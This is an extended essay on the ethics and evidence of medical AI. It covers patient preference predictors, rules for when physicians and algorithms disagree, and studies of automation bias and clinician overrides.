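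No one has yet fully built and tested a P4. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later defence of the idea, cites an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and used language models to simulate their answers to a social survey. The paper suggests that accuracy of around 85 per cent, as in the experiment, would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 per cent is the share of answers the simulations matched, divided by the share that participants themselves repeated two weeks later. If participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the simulations matched only 68 per cent, which is no better than the average surrogate, though surrogates were tested on different questions.

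Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those simulations worked from an interview transcript placed directly in the model's prompt, so they provide little evidence about a model trained on years of emails. Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If S once wrote about what she would want, her family should read her words, with the date and the context, instead of a model's paraphrase. If she never did, the model will fill the gap with what people generally say, in her style. Marchegiani would therefore use AI to search a patient's records and return relevant passages verbatim, leaving the decision to relatives and clinicians.

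The dilemma is slightly too simple, because evidence can also be scattered. S might have made a hundred remarks about independence, illness and her grandmother's last year, none of which settles the question alone, and a model could in principle combine them better than her grieving husband could. But he could check a quotation, not the model's way of combining the remarks. Since the decision could end her life, that is a good reason to prefer quotations until someone shows that the model's predictions are more accurate.

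### Evidence or decision?

Shalowitz and colleagues describe several uses for a predictor. It could inform surrogates, who would keep the final say, or it could replace them. Earp and colleagues defend only the first role, in which the output is one more piece of evidence and relatives and clinicians remain responsible for the decision. Critics worry that families will find it hard to go against a number that seems to settle the question.

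At the accuracy found so far, a model's prediction is more useful as evidence than as a final decision. If a daughter and a model are each right about 70 per cent of the time for patients like her mother, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 58 cases out of 100 and be right in 49 of those, or about 84 per cent. In the other 42 cases, each will be right half the time. The daughter can therefore be more confident when the model agrees with her, but a hospital has no reason to overrule her when the model disagrees.

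Even with a much better model, someone would still have to decide how probable it must be that S would refuse feeding before doctors stop it. If wrongly stopping is four times as bad as wrongly continuing, they should stop only when that probability is above 80 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. This threshold plays the same role as *w*, and a model that predicts her wishes about feeding does not provide it unless it also predicts how she would weigh the two mistakes.

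Developers also have to decide what to predict. In a post published by BMJ, people who wanted to build a resuscitation tool asked whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's record, what the patient would have wanted, or what patient and physician would have agreed on together. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse a drip that his deeper values favoured, and they would follow the values. That is reasonable, but a model's prediction could then contradict what the patient would actually have said, so the choice needs to be defended on moral as well as technical grounds.

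### When the recommendation is itself about ethics

Some researchers want to automate the advice that hospital ethicists give by training programs on past cases that ethicists labelled permissible or problematic. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, test the idea on a case that one of them encountered as an ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth began refusing his drugs. His nurses were distressed both by the risk to his health and by the thought of forcing him to take them.

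The ethicist told them that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right. But this patient would need force twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could help him in the long term only if he cooperated. The nurses could check this reasoning and repeat it to his family. A program might have reported that autonomy outweighed health in this case, but according to Byrnes and Robinson, that explains no more than saying a football team won because it scored more points.

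They then pose a dilemma about the program's authority. If staff may disregard its recommendations, they will follow only the ones they already agree with, so consulting it is pointless. If staff must comply, nothing prevents a bad recommendation from taking effect. A typing error, for example, could lead the program to recommend forcing the drugs on the patient, and the nurses would have to do it.

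Byrnes and Robinson reject the comparison with a human ethicist, whom staff may also disregard. An ethicist gives reasons that staff feel some pressure to answer, and can ask about facts that nobody thought to mention, while the program has only the information a clinician typed in.

The first half of the dilemma seems overstated. Staff consult the program because they are undecided, and optional advice can sway an undecided person if its source has a good record. But no test, such as a biopsy, can show whether forcing the drugs on the patient would have been right. A program's record would show only how often it agreed with ethicists, so its advice would be evidence of what ethicists usually think.

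The program's recommendation could also serve as a default, with a human ethicist hearing the case if staff object. Byrnes and Robinson argue that keeping ethicists to check the program removes the saving that made it attractive, but that applies only if the ethicists review every case, not just the disputed ones. This arrangement would still miss mistakes that nobody on the ward noticed.

### What a patient can hand over

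Suppose a model could predict with perfect accuracy which treatment the teacher would choose. A surgeon who relied on that prediction to remove her larynx without asking her would still wrong her, because she was able to decide about her own life and the surgeon didn't let her. Raz's independence condition covers choices of this kind. Greater accuracy could not transfer the decision to an algorithm, because the prediction of her choice was already correct.

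A patient may hand over part of the decision herself. She can ask the system to rank treatments by the values she has given it and decide to take whichever comes first, just as she might tell her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best. That choice binds her doctors only until she withdraws it, which she can do as long as she is still capable of deciding. A refusal on the morning of the operation, for example, overrides anything she signed the week before.

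A patient's choice to be bound by an algorithm matters more once she can no longer decide for herself. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a named surrogate or a predictor to decide their treatment. Earp and colleagues would presume in favour of using the P4 when a patient is known to have wanted it, but would still treat its output only as evidence. If people may entrust such decisions to a daughter who predicts their wishes correctly about 68 per cent of the time, it is hard to see why they may not entrust them to a model that does at least as well. The model's authority would then come from the patient, so her doctors would have a reason to respect it even if it were no more accurate than they are.

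Relatives may resist this. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. But a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. That is hard to accept when the surrogate's role rests on respect for what the patient wanted. A patient is entitled to want her daughter to decide, even if the daughter would guess wrongly and a model would guess correctly. She is also entitled to want to spare her daughter the decision.

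Such a directive should rest on adequate information, including how often the model is wrong and about which treatments. It should also be recent. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. The patient could also limit the model's authority, for example by asking her doctors to follow it unless her daughter remembers something she said that the model wasn't given.

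## What should happen when physician and algorithm disagree?

A patient's values can be clear while his physician and an algorithm disagree about the facts. The man with the mole wants a referral if he may have cancer, but his physician and the algorithm disagree about whether he may. A practice that hasn't yet decided whether to make the algorithm's output binding needs a rule for such cases. Philosophers have a theory of how two equally good judges should respond when they disagree, and several writers have tried to apply it to medicine.

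### Disagreeing with an equal

Epistemic peers are equally good at answering a question and have the same evidence. Suppose two equally skilled dermatologists examine the same mole, and one thinks it malignant while the other thinks it harmless. According to the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defended in 2007, each should give the other's assessment as much weight as her own. Both may have felt 90 per cent sure, but neither now has good reason to think she is the one more likely to be right. Critics such as Thomas Kelly object that one of them may have reasoned better from the evidence, and that she needn't abandon her conclusion because of the other's mistake. In a hospital they would probably compare reasons, and one might find that she had missed something.

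Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied the idea of peer disagreement to medical algorithms in 2020. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes their definition, which requires two equally competent parties, and the passage where they ask how much weight a clinician should give to the algorithm's diagnosis. They think the idea fits badly here because the physician cannot question the algorithm's reasoning. One of the 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital interviewed for *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) made the same complaint, saying that a colleague can give arguments and listen to the reply, but with the AI "it ends with a suggestion".

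Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, argues that an opaque algorithm is not the physician's peer. It has learned from far more data than any physician, so the two don't have the same evidence, and it can neither reason about a case as a physician does nor recognise the limits of its knowledge. Hirmiz also denies that it is the physician's superior, mainly because it lacks understanding. But under Elga's test, which Hirmiz quotes, the algorithm is the superior if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right when the two disagree. Its lack of understanding matters to that test only if it affects how often the algorithm is right in those cases. A hospital can measure how often it is right by following up the patients.

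### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from how physicians already use second opinions. A patient may ask for one, a physician may consult a colleague, or the rules may require one, as in German breast cancer screening. If the physician in charge gets a second opinion that agrees with her own, she has no reason to think she is wrong. If it disagrees, she has to justify keeping her diagnosis or adopting the other one, and she can usually do so by discussing the evidence with her colleague.

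When an algorithm disagrees with the physician, she has the same burden of proof as when a colleague does, but she can't discuss the case with it or persuade it. If she could adjust its settings, she might adjust them until it agreed with her. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose the **rule of disagreement**. The physician makes her own diagnosis and then consults the algorithm. If it agrees, its output replaces a human second opinion. If it contradicts her, the conflict "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". Luxton (2022), commenting on the proposal in *AI decision-support*, more clearly calls this a third opinion, and notes that the rule leaves the final decision to a person.

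Kempt and Nagel accept that algorithms may become more accurate than the average physician. But they argue that following an algorithm for that reason would decide the dispute in favour of one side without resolving it, and that nobody could take responsibility for a mistake. They compare the algorithm to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can ask him to explain it. In their view, the physician in charge must not adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

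But it would be strange for the physician to ignore the dead man's opinion if he was right more often than she is and nobody else was available. She could answer for relying on it, just as she answers for relying on a laboratory result. Kempt and Nagel also deny that a dissenting output is simply evidence against her diagnosis, because they consider a second opinion to be a peer's assessment. But since they deny that anyone can have a peer disagreement with an algorithm, "evidence" seems the natural word for what the algorithm provides.

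They acknowledge that the algorithm's speed is of little use if a physician has to diagnose every patient first, and that the rule doesn't help places that are short of physicians. They make an exception where no physician is available, because some care is better than none. According to *Agree to disagree*, another commentary, disputes will become more frequent as hospitals adopt more algorithms, partly because hospitals buy them to find abnormalities that physicians miss. Each dispute will take up a second physician's time.

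Some disputes can be settled without a second opinion. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) describe a physician who uses an algorithm to assess three patients for breast cancer. In the first case, the two disagree because she has copied the patient's previous treatment wrongly from the file. In the second, the algorithm misreads the images and reports that a patient who feels well is close to death. Both answers are defensible only in the third case, where the algorithm finds an early cancer and the physician finds none. It makes sense to look for a plain error before calling a colleague, provided that the physician doesn't label every output she dislikes a malfunction.

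Hirmiz has two objections to the rule. The first is that an algorithm is most valuable when it detects something no physician would, and a second physician will probably miss it too. The second is that the rule treats a dispute about a minor rash like a dispute about a tumour. She proposes a **rule of nudge**, under which the physician must neither obey a dissenting output nor ignore it, and should respond according to the stakes. In a grave case, the physician might consult several experts and report the output to researchers even if all the experts reject it. If the physician's own treatment is unlikely to work and the algorithm's could do only slight, reversible harm, the physician might try the algorithm's. This is sensible advice, but it leaves nearly everything to the physician, whose judgement is in dispute.

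### Twenty-six disagreements

The value of any of these rules depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. Suppose a physician and an algorithm each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether to refer, and the physician is right in 80 and the algorithm in 90. If their errors are independent, meaning the algorithm is equally accurate whether the physician is right or wrong, both are right in 72 cases (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the physician is right in 8 of these and the algorithm in 18.

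Always following the algorithm gives 90 correct decisions. If the physician overrides it at random in half of their disagreements, she will be right in about 4 of her 13 overrides, and the algorithm will be right in about 9 of the 13 disagreements in which she follows it. The total falls to about 85. But if she overrides it only six times and is right four times, she corrects four errors and introduces two, so the total rises to 92.

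An override improves accuracy only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The physician is right in 31 per cent of the disputes, so she needs some sign of when she is likely to be right, such as a fact about the patient or unusually strong certainty. The sign must be more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as common in the disputes where she is right as in those where she is wrong. Whatever prompted her six overrides was present in 4 of the 8 disputes where she was right (50 per cent) and 2 of the 18 where she was wrong (11 per cent), so it was 4.5 times as common when she was right.

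A physician's feeling of certainty may not be a good enough sign that overriding the algorithm is right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The task wasn't medical, and only clinical studies can show how well physicians choose when to override an algorithm.

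These totals also count all errors as equally bad. If a missed melanoma is nine times as bad as a needless referral, referring a patient is worthwhile when the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 10, so overrides that add a referral can do more good than harm overall even if most of them are wrong. Overrides that cancel a referral would need to be right more than nine times in ten. A hospital could therefore reasonably allow physicians to add referrals but not to cancel them.

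### What the arithmetic means for Raz

Raz's normal justification thesis seems to make the algorithm's outputs binding here if the physician's only choices are to always comply, which would make her right in 90 of 100 cases, or to always follow her own judgement, which would make her right in 80. But she can also override the algorithm selectively, and if she can choose her overrides as well as in the example, she would make two more correct decisions per 100 cases than if she treated every output as binding.

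Raz's thesis is better read as supporting pre-emption only where the physician can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones. If she can recognise six disputes in which she is usually right, the algorithm may still have authority over her in the other 20. A defender of Raz could reply that the thesis compares only the two policies, so the algorithm's outputs bind her even in those six. That would be an odd result, because in Raz's theory authority exists to help people act on the reasons they have.

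The physician also needs evidence that she can recognise the cases in which she should override the algorithm. If her overrides are right only half the time, she still has about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of six right. Getting 40 out of 60 right would be hard to attribute to luck, but at six overrides per 100 cases, the hospital would need 1,000 cases to collect 60 overrides, and would have to establish who was right in each one.

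### Errors they share

The errors of physicians and algorithms are often correlated. A blurred photograph or an unusual melanoma can mislead both, and an algorithm trained on physicians' diagnoses may reproduce their mistakes. Throughout the table, the physician is right in 80 cases and the algorithm in 90, and only the number that both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Physician right | Algorithm right | Total with perfect overrides |
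|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 8 | 18 | 98 |
| 6 | 18 | 4 | 14 | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The more errors the physician and the algorithm share, the less the physician can gain by overriding it. In the last row, she is wrong whenever they disagree, so she should always follow the algorithm. But they also agree on ten wrong answers, which Rosenbacke (2025) calls false confirmation errors. Under the rule of disagreement, those cases never go to anyone else.

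Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, want a second human opinion even when the algorithm agrees with the physician. They argue that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does, because without knowing the algorithm's reasons, nobody can tell whether the two agree or reached the same answer by coincidence. According to *AI and XAI second opinion*, their dispute with Kempt and Nagel depends on how common and how harmful false confirmation is.

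Hirmiz answers with the example of a couple who choose the same wedding cake, one for its sweetness and the other for its texture. It is still the right cake to order, even though their reasons differ. The comparison is weak because diagnoses, unlike tastes, can be false, but a better argument supports her conclusion. Two methods that rely on different features of a mole are less likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence for a diagnosis than agreement between methods that rely on the same feature.

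Checking every agreement would also be expensive. If their errors are independent, the physician and the algorithm agree in 74 cases and are both wrong in 2 of them. A second physician who is right 80 per cent of the time would object to about 16 of the 74, and fewer than two of those objections would be correct. The check would be more useful if the two shared ten errors, though a second physician may well make the same ones. A hospital could start by sending a random sample of agreed cases for biopsy or specialist review to estimate how many errors the physician and the algorithm share.

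### Facts the algorithm never received

Private information has the opposite effect, because it lets the physician identify her good overrides. Hirmiz compares her to a chess player who gives up her queen. A chess program would rate the move a blunder, but the player knows that she will capture her friend's queen in return and that he can't play well without it. In one of Hirmiz's medical examples, an algorithm recommends drugs to lower a trans woman's high oestrogen. Her physician would spot the error at once, because the woman takes oestrogen deliberately.

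The six well-chosen overrides could be disputes in which the patient reported that a mole had bled, which the algorithm wasn't told. Of the 26 disputes, the physician might be right in 4 of these 6 and in 4 of the other 20, with the algorithm right in the remaining 16 of those 20. She would then do best by overriding when a patient reports bleeding and complying otherwise. This gives some support to the common view that physicians may depart from an output when they know something it didn't take into account. But the information has to improve her decisions. If she had been right in only one of the six, overriding because of the patients' reports would have led to more errors than complying. If developers later add bleeding to the algorithm's inputs, it may stop making those errors, and she would lose her reason to override.

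### Five rules compared

The table shows how five rules would perform in the 100 cases with independent errors.

| Rule for disagreements | Correct decisions | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Physician decides | 80 | None |
| Algorithm decides | 90 | None |
| Third opinion | About 93 | A second physician is right in 80 per cent of disputes |
| Patient decides | 80 to 90 | Patients always follow the physician (80) or always the algorithm (90) |
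| Override with recorded reasons | 92 | Six overrides, four of them right |

Letting the physician decide wastes most of the algorithm's advantage if she never changes her mind. One alternative is to combine the two judgements. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which a hospital might average the probabilities that the clinician and the algorithm give to each diagnosis. If the physician thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of melanoma and the algorithm returns 0.2 per cent, the average is about 10 per cent. That is far above a referral threshold of 1 per cent, so the patient is referred. With such a low threshold, averaging effectively lets a worried physician make the decision.

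Letting the **algorithm decide** is simple and, in this example, fairly accurate, but it prevents the physician from correcting the algorithm's errors. A hospital could give the algorithm the final decision only over physicians it outperforms, as Raz's thesis would suggest. Kempt and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, in which the algorithm offers a diagnosis only if its confidence is well above the physician's own success rate for that disease. They object that this would shift the burden of proof heavily onto her and discourage her from suggesting rare diseases. That is a real danger if she fears for her score, since rare diagnoses are often wrong but occasionally save a life.

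The third opinion does best here, but the figure assumes that the second physician's errors are independent of everyone else's. The disputed cases may be unusually hard. If she is right in only 16 of the 26, the total is 88, which is worse than the algorithm alone despite 26 extra consultations. Hirmiz's first objection also becomes correct as algorithms improve. If two independent physicians who are each right 80 per cent of the time both disagree with the algorithm, they should prevail when it is right 90 per cent of the time, but not when it is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, letting the second physician break the tie produces worse decisions than following the algorithm.

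Letting the **patient decide** works well when the dispute is about treatment, where the answer depends on what she wants. It works less well when the dispute is about whether a mole is malignant, because she usually can't tell whether the physician or the algorithm is right. She may still want a biopsy to settle the question, even though it will leave a scar, and a practice with enough appointments has little reason to refuse.

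**Override with recorded reasons** makes the algorithm's output a default that the physician can reject by writing down why. It costs much less than a third opinion and gives the hospital the data it needs to improve the rule. After a year or two, the hospital might find that overrides citing a symptom the algorithm didn't receive are usually right, while those citing the look of the mole are usually wrong. It could then keep allowing the first kind and require a third opinion for the second. A physician can always write something, though, so the hospital has to check the reasons against what happened to the patients.

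### Whom people say they would follow

*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 229 patients in Cologne who were due to have a scan. If a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 67 per cent would follow the physician and 3 per cent the AI, while 24 per cent were undecided and 6 per cent didn't answer. The paper also reports that 96.2 per cent would follow the physician, but that figure covers only the 159 patients who chose a side. The patients rated physicians as better at making an accurate diagnosis, so many may have chosen the side they thought more likely to be right.

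In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022) surveyed students about treatment disputes between a physician and an algorithm described as well-tested and accurate. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5 per cent agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4 per cent that the algorithm's should. In a separate question, 30.5 per cent agreed that the patient should choose. The students answered in October 2019, in the first days of their first semester, so the results are weak evidence of how practising physicians would behave.

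Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado (2024), in *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, asked physicians at a large Brazilian hospital whose judgment to follow when a physician and an AI disagree. If the two were equally accurate, 53.1 per cent wanted a third opinion and 44.4 per cent would follow the physician. If the AI was more accurate, 67.5 per cent wanted a third opinion, 18.1 per cent would follow the physician and only 11 per cent would follow the AI. Accuracy therefore seems to matter to physicians, but most of those who changed their answer seem to have moved to a third opinion rather than to the AI. Only 2.4 per cent of the physicians who received the survey took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than those who did not.

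These surveys can help a hospital predict which rules its staff and patients will tolerate, but they don't show which rule is legitimate. In a clinic where the algorithm is right in 18 of 26 disputes, patients who side with the physician will usually be siding with the wrong judgment. A patient may be entitled to make that choice for herself, but her preference gives a hospital no reason to impose it on the six patients in Cologne who would rather have followed the AI. If the surveys had favored the algorithm instead, that wouldn't have given it any authority either.

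## Do decisions improve when the physician can overrule the algorithm?

A physician who is less accurate than an algorithm when working alone can become more accurate than it by overruling it in six well-chosen cases out of 100, but only experiments can show whether physicians choose that well. A suitable experiment compares, on the same cases, the decisions physicians make alone, the decisions the algorithm makes alone, and the decisions physicians make when they can see the algorithm's output and reject it. It also needs a reference standard, which is a set of answers reliable enough to judge all the decisions against.

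Many trials never test the algorithm by itself. Suppose physicians are right in 70 of 100 cases without an algorithm and in 80 with it. The hospital has a good reason to buy it, but the comparison doesn't show whether letting physicians overrule it improved decisions. Letting them do so led to ten fewer correct decisions if the algorithm alone would have been right in 90 cases, and to five more if it would have been right in 75.

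### Early experiments

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from the end of 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used it scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the findings they listed for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a researcher gave GPT-4 the same cases with a carefully prepared prompt, its median score was 92 per cent.

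The researchers had not expected GPT-4 to score higher than both groups. The trial didn't measure whether the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. The physicians wrote their own prompts, so some may never have seen an answer as good as the one the researcher got. The scoring also rewarded listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does more readily than a physician with an hour for six cases.

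*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more likely to succeed when people outperformed the AI, and when the task was to create something. So letting a physician overrule an algorithm seems most useful when she is the better judge, which is also when few people would want to give the algorithm the final say.

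### A better algorithm that did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a more accurate algorithm can fail to help. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without an algorithm's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. The 2019 algorithm was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy by 4 per cent.

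The radiologists did take the algorithm into account, and their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to its predictions. This made them more accurate when the algorithm was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that the patient didn't have the disease.

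Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The algorithm also returns 75 per cent because of the same shadow. If she treats this as new evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to 1 and becomes 90 per cent sure, when she should have stayed at 75. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, only the second mistake can by itself make a radiologist do worse than she would alone.

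Raz's pre-emption thesis is meant to prevent this kind of double counting. But in this experiment, the radiologists' readings contained information that the algorithm's predictions lacked. One measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease receives a higher score than one without it. This was 0.85 for the algorithm and would have been 0.88 for someone who perfectly combined its predictions with the radiologists' readings. Complete deference would lose that small gain, though the radiologists did not achieve it.

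Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually let either the radiologist or the algorithm decide a case alone, depending on what the algorithm predicts. For instance, the algorithm might decide the X-rays it confidently clears, while the uncertain ones go to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The radiologist would then never be in a position to overrule it. The best division depends on how much the hospital values radiologists' time, and it would change if they learned to combine the algorithm's predictions with their own readings properly. That may be hard to teach, since the participants had already studied 50 examples of the algorithm's output and passed a comprehension test.

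### Physicians with newer language models

Current language models are much more capable than GPT-4 in 2023, and physicians now seem to benefit from them. The latest version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2026 experiment with 101 American generalists. The cases were based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists, and at least three physicians had rated how much each possible action would help or harm the patient. Each participant wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked.

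The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI. They still scored below the leading models working alone, even though they could have copied GPT-5.4's suggestions. Some never consulted it. Those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and many left out appropriate recommendations it had made.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how the physicians would have scored if their plans had also included everything GPT-5.4 recommended. The merged plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or the advice they had obtained from GPT-5.4, so each had contributed something useful that the other missed. This is good evidence that physicians can improve on a recent model, but no physician in the experiment worked this way. It also supports only letting physicians add to the algorithm's plan, not letting them remove anything from it.

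Two features of the scoring may make that rule look better than it would be in a clinic. The raters considered medical harm to the patient and ignored costs, so a few unnecessary tests lowered a plan's score only slightly. The automated grader also counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Physicians writing to colleagues leave many routine steps unstated, so this grading may have exaggerated the models' advantage.

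In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about patient management, and half of the physicians had GPT-4. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes the improvement as modest and notes that physicians may benefit more when they are trained in AI or the software is designed for collaboration.

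Whether physicians diagnose a case before or after seeing the AI's advice may matter less than Kempt and Nagel assume when they tell the physician to diagnose first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI agent's suggestions with others who used the agent from the start. Both groups were substantially more accurate with the agent than without it, and those who used it from the start did about as well as the others or better. However, only five junior specialists made their own diagnosis first, so this is weak evidence against Kempt and Nagel's rule.

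### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A physician who can overrule an algorithm may follow it when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). An average score doesn't separate these errors, although they need opposite remedies.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured how often clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics followed harmful advice and how often they used advice to reduce a risk. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024 the officers could press a button to get GPT-4o's advice on the notes they had entered. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and judged that the advice contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115. The officers followed the advice fully in 25 of these and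 partly in 42. The panel also had safety concerns about 547 of the officers' original notes. GPT-4o addressed the clinical issues in nearly all the records, but the officers used its advice to reduce a risk in only 118.

The officers therefore adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations and took only about a fifth of the opportunities to make their care safer. This contrast, which the researchers emphasise, is somewhat unfair to the officers, because adopting a bad suggestion may mean adding one drug to a list, while correcting a risk may require another examination or test. The advice still removed more risks than it introduced, though nobody compared how serious those risks were.

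In other experiments, researchers have deliberately included wrong advice. In one, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings from a supposed AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

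These figures weaken the case for relying on the physician as a safeguard. If an algorithm read 95 of 100 mammograms correctly and the most experienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, they would correct about 2 of its 5 errors and reject about 17 of its 95 right answers, leaving about 80 correct readings. They might well behave differently with an algorithm that was so rarely wrong, perhaps rejecting fewer of its right answers and also noticing fewer of its errors.

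Physicians do better when they can easily check the output. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which a computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs. That failure rate is serious, but the clinicians had the tracing in front of them and caught the other three-quarters of the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

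The same review describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without it. It reports that correct advice multiplied their probability of a right decision by ten. This must mean the odds, since a probability above 10 per cent can't increase tenfold. Training seems to offer some protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, the more advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias.

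Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Researchers looked for systematic differences between the specialists' notes on these patients and on the others, and could barely tell the two groups apart. This suggests that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though it doesn't show that they were right to depart from them.

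### Overrides in a working hospital

In hospitals that already use AI, researchers can measure how often physicians override it over several years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, at an American health system. An algorithm moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert, but 389 radiologists made the final diagnoses.

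The radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the algorithm's negative results and 84 per cent of its alerts. They rejected 30 per cent of the alerts in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or simply stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit either explanation. Patients' death rates stayed about the same while each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled. This is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it provides little evidence about individual overrides.

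The radiologists also differed greatly from one another, even after five years. Some rejected half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless the first group received many more false alerts, some radiologists must have been rejecting true alerts or others accepting false ones. On Raz's theory, the algorithm might have authority over only some of the radiologists, and the hospital can't tell which ones from how often they disagree with it.

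Follow-up scans do not settle who was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the algorithm had not, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the algorithm agreed in 54 per cent of cases that the second scan showed no clot. There may never have been one, or it may have dissolved, since the patient would normally have received drugs to treat it. Fewer than 4 per cent of all patients had a second scan within that time, and they were probably not typical of the rest.

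### Do patients recover more often?

Few trials of language models have measured whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 9,691 patients in the same network of Kenyan clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the GPT-4o tool, which checked their notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. The officers were free to ignore the signal.

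Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favoured the tool, but the difference could still have been due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

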